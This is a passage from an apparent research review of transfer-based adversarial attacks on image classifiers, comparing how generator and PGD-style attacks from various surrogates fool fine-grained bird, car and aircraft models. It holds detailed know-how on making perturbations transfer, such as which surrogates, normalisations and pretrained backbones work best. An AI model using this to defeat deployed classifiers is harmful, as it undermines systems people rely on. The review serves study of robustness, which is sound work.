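Random normalisation works better than BIA's attention variant on small images, where attention gains nothing, but worse on the fine-grained targets. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small-image result. Small images have coarser features, and their classifiers normalise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the low-contrast images in training resemble what these classifiers receive. The normalisation argument can't explain why random normalisation also helps on birds, cars and aircraft, because those classifiers use the same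 constants as ImageNet models. That gain is also larger in percentage points (7.2 on average) than the gain on small images (2.7).

Ordinary data augmentation doesn't strengthen the attack as random normalisation does. Zhang and colleagues tried random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter. With VGG-19, this raised the average accuracy of the fine-grained targets from 58.7% to 62.3%, weakening the attack, while random normalisation lowered accuracy to 47.8%. They explain that ordinary augmentation hardly changes the distribution of the training images.

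That explanation seems incomplete, since colour jitter can also change brightness and contrast. Where the change happens may matter more. Augmentation presumably alters the photograph before it reaches the generator, so the generator can adapt its perturbation to the altered picture. Random normalisation comes after the generator, so the perturbation has to work however the surrogate's input is normalised.

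Random normalisation doesn't always combine well with attention. With ResNet-152, using both lowers fine-grained accuracy to 35.8%, further than either does alone. With DenseNet-169, the combination is less effective. Zhang and colleagues found that random normalisation strengthens VGG-16's response to the object in the picture but weakens DenseNet-169's, which would leave less of that response for the attention map to use.

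### Image size and object scale

The usual budget lets each colour value change by 10 out of 255 regardless of the image's size, but a larger image has more values to change. If the attack changes all $N$ values by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{N}, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad \frac{10}{255}\sqrt{3 \cdot 224^2} \approx 15.2 .$$

| Image width in pixels | Datasets | Longest perturbation |
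|---|---|---|
| 32 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 2.2 |
| 96 | STL-10 | 6.5 |
| 224 | ImageNet | 15.2 |
| 448 | birds, cars, aircraft | 30.4 |

Going from 224 to 448 pixels also doubles the Euclidean norm of the image, so the perturbation is no larger relative to the image. It could still do more damage. In the linear model of the target, the largest possible effect of an attack is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, this norm grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of inputs and would therefore double the largest possible effect.

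The proof covers only untrained networks. Training could change the result, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which ought to make classification easier. Two experiments suggest that larger images remain easier to attack after training. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs 64, 128 or 320 pixels wide to distinguish dogs from churches. The images varied in about the same number of independent ways at every size, yet PGD attacks were more effective at higher resolution.

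*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On one of them, Food-30, the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell from $3.15 \times 10^{-4}$ at 64 pixels to $0.57 \times 10^{-4}$ at 400. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical changes of about 4.5 and 1.9 on the 0 to 255 scale.

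Image width has a smaller effect than the square-root rule suggests. If doubling the width doubled an attack's effect, the necessary change would halve and its square would fall to 25% of its original value. When the width doubled from 128 to 256 pixels, the squared change fell only to 58% on Food-30 and 74% on a second dataset, VegSeed.

These experiments gave the attacker direct access to the model, so they don't measure transfer. But they suggest that a bird classifier with 448-pixel inputs should be easier to fool than the same classifier with 224-pixel inputs. The larger input size is therefore a poor explanation for PGD's weakness on fine-grained targets.

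A mismatch in scale is a more plausible explanation, at least for attacks like PGD that run the surrogate on the target images. In a picture twice as wide, the same feather pattern covers twice as many pixels in each direction, and the surrogate may not recognise it.

The clearest evidence on scale comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that perturbations computed on half-size images transferred poorly to other scales, and vice versa, even on the same network. The proposed explanation is that a convolutional network's activations change considerably with image size. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) confirms the problem and partly remedies it by varying the scale during the attack, which made the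 perturbations much more effective at sizes other than the original.

DIM's resizing is a mild version of that remedy, enlarging an image by at most about 10%, which is far too little to make up for a doubling. Larger changes of scale might help PGD and DIM against bird classifiers, provided the surrogate was trained normally. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained.

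BIA's generator loses almost none of its effect on the ResNet-50 targets when the image size changes, if the surrogate is VGG-16. This would make sense if the generator adds a texture that repeats every few pixels regardless of what the picture shows. The filters in the target's first layers cover the same number of pixels at either size, so they can respond to the texture as before.

One ImageNet target, Inception-v3, takes images 299 pixels wide, which allows a rough check on the effect of image size. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA removes 46% of Inception-v3's accuracy and 44% of that of ResNet-152, which takes 224-pixel images. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, it removes 49% and 82% respectively, but that gap may have more to do with Inception-v3's architecture than with its image size.

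Resizing an image after the attack can reduce transfer. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging adversarial images from 330 to 331 pixels was enough to destroy the transfer of both single-step and iterative attacks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 ImageNet models, also notes a significant loss from resizing, so images were cropped or given a white border instead whenever two models had different input sizes.

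The standard test on birds, cars and aircraft appears to avoid this loss because the attack works on images that already have the target's input size. An attacker who uploads a photograph to an unknown service can't assume the sizes will match. The published results may therefore overstate the attacker's success, though a coarse texture from a generator might survive resizing better than the perturbations in those older tests.

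### Generators trained on birds, paintings and X-rays

A fine-grained dataset might be a better source than ImageNet for attacks on other fine-grained datasets. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, having trained generators on 5,794 bird photographs with a bird classifier as the surrogate.

The table shows relative accuracy drops. The fine-grained figures are averages over the SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 targets. The last row shows BIA with an ImageNet ResNet-152, the ImageNet surrogate most similar to the bird classifier.

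| Source and attack | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | ImageNet | Small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, BIA | 53% | 27% | 37% | 40% | 12% |
| Birds, BIA with random normalisation | 51% | 39% | 45% | 47% | 14% |
| ImageNet, BIA | 39% | 35% | 55% | – | 24% |

The bird source has no evident advantage against other fine-grained targets. BIA removes more accuracy from the ImageNet models than from the car or aircraft classifiers, and the ImageNet source is more effective than the bird source on both cars and aircraft. The ImageNet source does worse only on birds, where the bird surrogate shares the target's classes and the bird-source generator was trained on the same photographs it attacks.

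However, the bird generator differs in its surrogate as well as its pictures, and it has about 220 times fewer pictures. If it also trained for a single pass through its data, it had about 360 training steps instead of 80,000. A bird dataset as large as ImageNet might do much better, and they conclude that a large source dataset is necessary.

Random normalisation has a different effect when the source is bird photographs rather than ImageNet. It adds 12 points to the drop on cars, 8 on aircraft and 6 on ImageNet, but nothing on birds. We would expect this pattern if it prepared the generator for unfamiliar statistics. It may help more with a narrow collection of bird photographs than with ImageNet, which already contains pictures of almost every brightness and contrast. These are single training runs, but a gain as large as the one on cars is unlikely to be due to chance.

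*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* provides a way to separate the pictures from the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues kept ChexNet, the pneumonia classifier, as CDA's surrogate and trained generators on three collections of pictures. They then attacked ImageNet photographs at a budget of 10, with these fooling rates:

| Training pictures | Approximate number | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
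|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Gaussian noise) | – | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| chest X-rays | 10,000 | 41% | 22% | 21% |
| paintings | 80,000 | 47% | 32% | 29% |
| comics | 50,000 | 48% | 34% | 32% |

X-rays are the worst training pictures, even though ChexNet was trained on X-rays. This could be because they are the smallest collection. But comics do slightly better than paintings despite having fewer pictures, so size isn't the only factor.

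Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which they consider important for deceiving ImageNet models, and that their X-ray generator still works much better than noise. That advantage is large on VGG-19, but on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 the generator beats noise by only about four points.

The choice of training images matters less when the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CDA fools VGG-19 on 86% of images after training on paintings, 89% after comics and 93% after ImageNet. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, the rates are 48%, 58% and 53%, so comics work better than ImageNet. Replacing ChexNet with the ImageNet ResNet-152 as the surrogate has a much larger effect, nearly doubling the fooling rate on VGG-19 when both attacks are trained on paintings.

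A surrogate with suitable features therefore matters more to an attacker than pictures of the right subject. The best-known success rates from this work, near 99%, come from generators trained on paintings or comics but against ImageNet classifiers, so only the pictures came from a different domain. For the strict setting with ChexNet, the rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion match the results at a perturbation budget of 32, at which Gaussian noise alone changes 40% to 61% of predictions.

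### Useful features and successful attacks

One way to judge whether two image collections require similar features is to reuse a network trained on one for the other. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks tend to transfer better when this kind of reuse works better.

They measure knowledge transfer by keeping the source model $f_S$ fixed, adding a linear layer $g$ on top and training only that layer for the new task. The smaller the remaining error, the better the knowledge transfers. For attacks from a model $f_1$ to a model $f_2$, they define

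$$\alpha_1(x) = \frac{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_1)\big)}{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_2)\big)},$$

where $\delta_1$ is the strongest perturbation against $f_1$, $\delta_2$ the strongest against $f_2$, and $\ell$ measures how far the output moves. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack does as much damage as a direct one. Averaging over images gives a single score.

This score does not measure the direction in which the output moves. Liang and colleagues show why direction matters with an example in which one model computes $x^2$ and the other computes $\operatorname{sign}(x)\,x^2$, for inputs between −1 and 1. A perturbation that changes one output as much as possible does the same to the other, so $\alpha_1 = 1$. But for negative inputs the two outputs move in opposite directions, and no linear layer can turn one model into the other. A second score, $\alpha_2$, measures whether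 the movements of the two outputs stay consistently related across images, and it is 0 in this example.

The theory connects attacks to knowledge in three steps:

1. The more fully attacks transfer, in size and direction, the more closely a linear layer on $f_S$ can match the gradients of the target model $f_T$.
2. If the gradients match, so do the outputs, provided that the functions are smooth and the two comparisons may use slightly different distributions of images.
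3. If the outputs match, the source model with its new layer solves the target's task nearly as well as $f_T$ does.

The steps also work in reverse, with some restrictions on the number of outputs. However, the exact relation in the first step involves a series of perturbations, each at right angles to the previous ones. The two scores cover only the strongest perturbation, so they only approximate this relation. The theory also assumes very small perturbations.

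In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of animals and vehicles. They then used the surrogates to craft PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 trained only on the vehicles in STL-10.

| Similarity of source to target | Accuracy when reused for the target task | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
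| 25% | 45.7% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.1% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.6% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.8% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Matching the subject nearly doubles the reused network's accuracy but raises $\alpha_1$ by only about a sixth. A surrogate trained without any vehicles works almost as well for attacking a vehicle classifier as one trained only on vehicles. Subject matter therefore seems to be a minor factor in the size of the damage. The direction score, by contrast, more than doubles, though about three quarters of that increase occurs in the first quarter of the similarity range.

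Liang and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.06 between $\alpha_1$ and the error of the reused network. The five averages in the table are much more closely related, so the −0.06 was presumably calculated from more detailed data, such as individual images. In another test, with five architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to STL-10, the correlation was −0.51. The link between useful features and successful attacks therefore holds in theory but is moderate at best in these experiments, none of which involved fine-grained classes.

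Kornblith and colleagues, in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), compared 16 ImageNet architectures on 12 datasets. For each architecture, they trained a new classifier on its fixed ImageNet features, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from scratch. On two fine-grained datasets, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft, ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy only slightly over training from scratch.

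A network trained from scratch may learn features from car photographs that are similar to those learned from ImageNet. Pretraining would then add little accuracy even though the features overlap a great deal. A small gain from pretraining therefore does not show that ImageNet features have little in common with those that cars and aircraft require, or that attacks should transfer badly to both. The theory of Liang and colleagues concerns fixed features with a new layer, not the advantage over a network trained from scratch.

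The attack results don't follow the benefit of pretraining either. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA does more damage on aircraft than on birds, but less on cars than on birds. If the benefit of pretraining determined how well attacks transfer, BIA should do more damage on both aircraft and cars than on birds, or less on both.

### Surrogates trained on the target's own dataset

*IDATA*, the diffusion-based attack from 2026, is tested on birds and cars, but these tests measure transfer between models rather than between datasets. In each test, a ResNet-50, a SENet154 and an SE-ResNet101 are trained on the same dataset, and each serves in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other two.

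The attack's loss is the surrogate's cross-entropy on the image's true label, which suits a surrogate with the same classes as the target. The attack encodes the photograph with a diffusion model, changes only the low-frequency part of the encoded image, and decodes the result. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the two other networks misclassify an average of 84.0% of the altered bird images and 86.3% of the altered car images. These error rates include mistakes the networks already make on unaltered photographs, where their error rates are 20% to 26%.

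The comparison attacks in the same test are more informative here, because one of them is DIM. Its error rates allow a comparison with the results from ImageNet surrogates. The next table shows the relative accuracy drop under DIM, averaged over all pairs of surrogate and target:

| Surrogates | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| four ImageNet classifiers | 26% | 17% |
| classifiers trained on the target's dataset | 45% | 53% |

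DIM works much better from a surrogate trained on the target's dataset than from one trained on ImageNet, and the difference is larger for cars than for birds. This may be because ImageNet's 59 bird classes already teach its models some of the distinctions between bird species. Nakka and Salzmann likewise found stronger transfer with a VGG-16 trained on cars.

The two tests use the same three target backbones but differ in other ways. The *IDATA* targets are less accurate before the attack than the usual ones (74% to 80%, compared with 87% to 94%), so more of their correct answers are probably borderline. The comparison attacks also ran with their own default settings, which may include a larger budget than 10. And a surrogate trained on the target's dataset shares its classes, image size, statistics and subjects, so the table can't show which of these makes the attack stronger.

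## Shared pretraining and similar architectures

Like the usual surrogates (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169), the standard bird, car and aircraft classifiers are all convolutional networks whose training began on ImageNet. If the attacks rely on either similarity, the published results may not hold for a fine-grained classifier with different pretraining or a different architecture.

### What the targets inherit from ImageNet

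Chen and colleagues start DCL training from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues presumably did the same with SENet154 and SE-ResNet101, since networks of that size would be hard to train on 6,000 bird photographs alone. Each target is then an ImageNet classifier with a new last layer and some further training.

A perturbation that fools VGG-16 often fools an ImageNet ResNet-50 too, and a bird classifier fine-tuned from that ResNet-50 may keep the same weakness. This would explain why BIA from VGG-16 harms the fine-grained ResNet-50s about as much as the ImageNet one, provided that fine-tuning barely changes the features that BIA disrupts. PGD would be less effective because fine-tuning discards the layer that draws ImageNet's class boundaries.

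Caltech warns that CUB-200-2011 overlaps with ImageNet, but this is a separate and probably minor issue. A generator trained on a few of the test birds processed each of them only once among 1.28 million pictures. BIA with VGG-16 also does more damage on aircraft than on birds, although no such warning applies to the aircraft photographs. The overlap could even make the attack look slightly weaker, because a backbone trained on some of the test birds may classify them more confidently.

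None of the four usual surrogates is the pretrained model from which a target was fine-tuned. Each surrogate was trained on the same images and labels as that model, but has different weights. Most research on attacking fine-tuned models gives the attacker more, namely the exact weights from which the target started.

### Attacks that use the target's own backbone

Let $h(x)$ be the features that the original backbone computes for an image, $h'(x)$ those of the fine-tuned one, and $r = h' - h$ the difference that fine-tuning made. An attack that changes $x$ to $x'$ then changes the target's features by

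$$h'(x') - h'(x) = \big[h(x') - h(x)\big] + \big[r(x') - r(x)\big].$$

An attacker who has the original backbone can make the first bracketed term large. The attack still fails if the second term cancels most of the first, or if the new classifier ignores the perturbed features. But ordinary fine-tuning uses only unaltered photographs, so it doesn't specifically train the network to cancel perturbations.

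In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches before processing it. They compared eighth-layer features from the original and fine-tuned models and found them more alike for attacked images than for clean ones. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the response to clean images more than the response to the perturbation. However, a strong perturbation may push all images towards similar features, which alone could raise the similarity.

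How much of the network changes depends on the method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer 768 values wide and a rank of 8, the correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. AdaptFormer also freezes the original weights and adds small trainable modules beside them.

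Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned transformers in all three ways on ten datasets, including the usual birds, cars and aircraft. Their attack, DTA, runs PGD on the original transformer with a budget of 10 and minimises the average similarity between clean and attacked tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\ f^k(x')_t\big),$$

where $f^k(x)_t$ is the output of layer $k$ for token $t$. DTA tries the first layer for three steps and stops there if the average falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks all layers from the fourth to the twelfth together, picks the four whose features changed most, and attacks those again.

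They compared it with Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbation (PAP), which Ban and Dong proposed in 2022. PAP adds one fixed pattern to every image. The attacker computes the pattern by making the activations of early layers as large as possible on the pretraining images, so PAP needs no images from the target's domain.

The reported "success rate" includes images that the target model misclassifies even without an attack, which matters because the aircraft classifiers are only 48% to 67% accurate before the attack. The table therefore gives relative accuracy drops, averaged over birds, cars and aircraft. AugReg is a supervised pretraining method, while DINO and MAE use no labels.

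| Attack | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | AugReg | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| PAP | DINO | 15% | 32% | 54% |
| PAP | MAE | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| DTA | AugReg | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| DTA | DINO | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| DTA | MAE | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Full fine-tuning gives almost no protection against DTA, but it helps against the weaker PAP when the backbone comes from AugReg or DINO. Zheng and colleagues suggest that PAP works so well on MAE because MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches, which makes its early layers important, and PAP attacks early layers. AugReg and DINO models are more vulnerable in their middle and deep layers.

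PAP also has mixed results on other backbones. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports success rates of 25% to 47% for PAP's basic version on six self-supervised networks, including DINO.

LoRA usually leaves a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, but not always. On the same three datasets, an older feature attack called NRDM removes 70% of the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned MAE models and 64% of the accuracy of those tuned with LoRA.

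Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found a much larger benefit from full fine-tuning. They adapted three transformers to ImageNet and tested them on Imagenette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Their feature attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original backbone's clean and attacked features, after subtracting the average feature vector. Their label attack uses a classifier trained on top of the original backbone. These are the accuracies that remain after each attack:

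| Attack | Backbone | Original backbone | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Features | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Features | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| Labels | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Labels | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Labels | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

The size of the perturbation probably explains part of the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues fix the peak signal-to-noise ratio at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 per colour value, while DTA can change each value by up to 10. In the earlier results for different budgets, even BIA barely works at a budget of 4.

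The amount of fine-tuning data may also matter. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million images can change the weights much more than fine-tuning on 3,334 aircraft images. If so, fine-grained classifiers are harder to defend because their small training sets leave the weights closer to their pretrained values. Neither study tested this by varying the amount of data.

The label attack works at least as well as the feature attack on every adapted model. This fits the argument about class boundaries, because fine-tuning doesn't change the classes here, whereas a label attack on a bird classifier can't rely on shared classes.

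A larger study varies the target's dataset and tuning method separately. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, derived 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, all pretrained without labels. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two fine-grained ones, Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Oxford Flowers-102. For each backbone, they trained every layer of some classifiers and only the new top layers of others.

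An attacker can try to exploit the shared backbone in at least two ways. In a proxy attack, the attacker fine-tunes another copy of the backbone and attacks its class scores. In a backbone attack, the attacker runs PGD on the backbone alone to push its output features away from those of the clean image.

Proxy attacks are nearly as strong as a direct attack when only the target's new layers were trained, but much weaker when all its weights were. They are also weaker on pets and flowers than on the CIFAR datasets. Not knowing how the target was tuned weakens the attack most, followed by not knowing its dataset, while the number of new layers hardly matters. The backbone attack, which ignores labels, again depends less on what happened after pretraining. It is stronger than almost all the proxy attacks, and Arakelyan and colleagues report that it remains effective whatever the tuning method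 or dataset.

The claim that the backbone attack beats "strong" black-box attacks is less convincing, because the comparison attack is limited to ten queries of the target per image. The paper notes that such methods normally need between 1,000 and 100,000.

They also compare the backbone attack with a proxy attack in which the attacker knows everything about the target's training except its final weights. The backbone attack does as well or better, with only marginal differences on pets and flowers. But the proxies start from the same ResNet-50 as the targets, so both attackers have the pretrained model, and the test can't show how well an attacker would do without it.

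### Attacks without the target's ancestor

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer better between fine-tuned models than between networks trained independently. In its black-box test, the attacker has data from a domain similar to the target's and fine-tunes a surrogate from the same large model as the target. A shared source model therefore helps attacks transfer, but they do not necessarily need one.

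The most relevant test is Li, Wu and colleagues' evaluation of CDTA, because they trained all the fine-grained target models from scratch. The attack still fooled these models on 82% of bird images and 94% of dish images, but on only 28% of flower images.

Attacks from ImageNet models can therefore succeed on targets without pretraining, at least at the larger budget of 16 used there. But Li and colleagues didn't test pretrained versions of the same classifiers, so we can't tell how much pretraining would have added to their success. Pretraining may matter more for BIA, which beats CDA on the DCL targets but not on these, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

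*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* also describes attacks that succeeded when the attacker's and target's networks were pretrained on different datasets. The attacker's network was pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the target was a traffic-sign classifier built on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Shared ImageNet pretraining is not enough to make an attack transfer. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on one transformer backbone and tested them on others, using 18 in total. All except the DINOv2 models had been trained on ImageNet, but the attacks transferred only occasionally and without a clear pattern. They often failed even between backbones of different sizes from the same family. These attacks perturb one image at a time by a small amount, so a generator with a perturbation budget of 10 might transfer better.

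An attacker who can query the target can make up for some of the missing information. In *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) consider targets fine-tuned from an ImageNet network that may differ in architecture from the attacker's, such as a product classifier built on VGG-16 and attacked with a ResNet-50. The standard bird, car and aircraft tests use the same setup, but without queries.

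They deal with the missing labels by translating each target class into ImageNet classes. For target class $k$, they average the surrogate's predicted probabilities over $n_k$ example images:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j:\,y_j=k} f_s(x_j).$$

An alarm clock might be represented as a mixture of "analog clock", "digital clock" and "wall clock". The surrogate's gradient with respect to this mixture guides a search in the compressed representation inside a perturbation generator, and the target's outputs correct the search. The method may help less for aircraft variants, because a Boeing 737-300 and a 737-400 will have nearly the same mixture if the surrogate gives them nearly the same probabilities.

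### Convolutional networks and transformers

For architecture, the widest evidence comes from *NAT*, which attacks 41 ImageNet classifiers with generators built on VGG-16. All the targets share the surrogate's training images and classes, so the differences between them come mainly from their design and training methods. These are average fooling rates at a budget of 10:

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 7 transformers |
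|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 32.7% | 18.9% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| *NAT*, one try | 84.0% | 53.6% | 25.0% |
| *NAT*, ten tries | 93.9% | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| *NAT*, forty tries | 96.2% | 79.1% | 53.5% |

Every attack loses most of its effect on transformers. LTP, the strongest of the older attacks on convolutional networks, is the weakest on transformers. Noise alone may account for some of the 15% to 19%, since Gaussian noise changed about as many predictions of convolutional networks in tests by Naseer and colleagues.

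The groups are only a rough guide to similarity. The middle group includes both ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network, and CrossViT, which is mostly a transformer. With one try, *NAT* fools ConvNeXt on 71% of images and CrossViT on 19%. AlexNet is a plain stack of convolutional layers like VGG-16, but it is the hardest convolutional network to fool, at 50%.

These results are also relevant to *NAT*'s warning about its fine-grained targets, whose backbones all derive from ResNet. The four ImageNet models with ResNet in their name have an average fooling rate of 85%, close to the 84% for all convolutional networks. The fine-grained results may therefore be fairly typical of convolutional classifiers, but they probably overstate how vulnerable a transformer-based bird classifier would be.

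The usual fine-grained tests don't include classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained transformer. Zheng and colleagues test such classifiers, and DTA removes nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy, but only because the attacker has the same pretrained transformer. An attacker with only VGG-16 would presumably do far worse.

### Transformer surrogates

A transformer surrogate largely removes this weakness. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* introduces dSVA, a generator trained against two transformers at once. The two, DINO and MAE, have the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. DINO was trained to give matching outputs for different views of a picture, which favours overall shape, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture.

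At each layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. It compares queries with keys to decide which patches to combine, and the values carry the content. BIA's approach would be to attack the layer's output. dSVA instead attacks DINO's keys $K$ and MAE's queries $Q$ in the second-to-last layer:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\cos\big(S_D\odot K(x'),\ S_D\odot K(x)\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big(S_M\odot Q(x'),\ S_M\odot Q(x)\big).$$

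The maps $S_D$ and $S_M$ give more weight to the patches that each transformer attends to in the clean image, much as BIA's attention variant does for convolutional features.

The next table shows average fooling rates on ImageNet at a budget of 10. ViT-B/16 has the same transformer design as DINO and MAE but was trained with labels.

| Attack and surrogate | 6 convolutional networks | 5 transformers |
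|---|---|---|
| CDA, DenseNet-169 | 86% | 41% |
| BIA, DenseNet-169 | 84% | 23% |
| CDA, ViT-B/16 | 85% | 64% |
| BIA, ViT-B/16 | 34% | 13% |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 92% | 64% |

Using a transformer as the surrogate roughly halves BIA's effect on both groups, while CDA, which attacks labels, becomes as strong as dSVA on transformers. So the advantage of attacking features depends on finding suitable features in each architecture. A transformer layer's full output seems to be a poor choice, and it also performed worse than keys or queries in dSVA's experiments.

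On birds, cars and aircraft, the targets are again the DCL classifiers. This table gives success rates averaged over the three datasets for each backbone, with attention weighting for all the dSVA versions:

| Attack and surrogate | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | All nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA, VGG-19 | 72% | 47% | 39% | 53% |
| BIA, ResNet-152 | 54% | 68% | 33% | 52% |
| BIA, DenseNet-169 | 90% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
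| dSVA, DINO only | 47% | 54% | 54% | 52% |
| dSVA, MAE only | 47% | 66% | 42% | 52% |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 64% | 79% | 66% | 70% |

Two transformers trained without labels thus work about as well against these convolutional classifiers as the best convolutional surrogate. This is strong evidence that the surrogate and target don't need similar architectures or training objectives for attacks to transfer. Both were still trained on ImageNet images, assuming that all the targets started from ImageNet weights.

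The results differ greatly between backbones, which the average doesn't show. On SENet154, dSVA reaches 80% on birds, 68% on cars and 90% on aircraft, while BIA from DenseNet-169 reaches 66%, 52% and 60%. On ResNet-50, BIA does better, with 83%, 92% and 96%, compared with 76%, 47% and 69% for dSVA.

BIA also does better against SENet154 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate than with DenseNet-169. It reaches 68%, 58% and 78%, which cuts dSVA's lead to 9–12 points. In the original tests by Zhang and colleagues, BIA from DenseNet-169 removed about 70% of the SENet154 aircraft classifier's accuracy, so the 60% here may come from a weaker training run.

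Attacks do not always transfer best between similar architectures, and ResNet-152 gives the clearest evidence of this. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, BIA succeeds 93% of the time with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 86% with DenseNet-169. Against ResNet-50s trained on birds, cars or aircraft, it succeeds 54% of the time with ResNet-152 and 90% with DenseNet-169. An attacker who chose between the two surrogates by their success against the ImageNet model would therefore pick the less effective one for the fine-grained targets.

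The same table shows stronger results for BIA with VGG-19 than Zhang and colleagues found. In their tests it was unexpectedly weak, removing at most 45% of the accuracy of any fine-grained ResNet-50. The dSVA experiments apparently use newly trained BIA generators, and with VGG-19 these succeed on 62% of birds, 71% of cars and 83% of aircraft. Even if the new figures include the targets' ordinary mistakes, that explains only a small part of the difference. An unlucky training run is now a more plausible explanation for the original result than the VGG-16 repetitions alone suggested.

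Architecture may also explain why BIA does better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with VGG-19 as the surrogate (39% and 68%) than with DenseNet-169 (22% and 46%). The classifiers for these two datasets resemble VGG, and the dSVA paper attributes BIA's success with VGG-19 to this resemblance. CDA shows the opposite pattern, with 13% and 31% from VGG-19 and 27% and 53% from DenseNet-169, so resemblance to the target evidently doesn't help every attack.

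### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could train against several surrogates, hoping to find a perturbation that fools them all. Zhang and colleagues tried this for BIA, but training against the four surrogates together worked no better overall on the SENet154 targets than training against DenseNet-169 alone.

The ensemble may still be useful because an attacker can't know in advance that DenseNet-169 will be the best choice. Attacking with VGG-16 alone would have left the bird classifier with 53.0% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the ensemble of all four models.

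dSVA gains more from combining surrogates. DINO and MAE each succeed on about 52% of images across the nine fine-grained targets, and together they reach 70%. On SENet154 the pair reaches 79%, compared with 66% for the better of the two. It also does more damage there than BIA's four-network ensemble, which removes 66% of the accuracy on birds, 51% on cars and 60% on aircraft.

The two transformers have the same architecture but learned different tasks, whereas BIA's four surrogates have different architectures but all learned to predict ImageNet labels. Differences in what the surrogates learned may therefore improve transfer more than differences in architecture. Training BIA against two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, would test this while keeping the architecture fixed.
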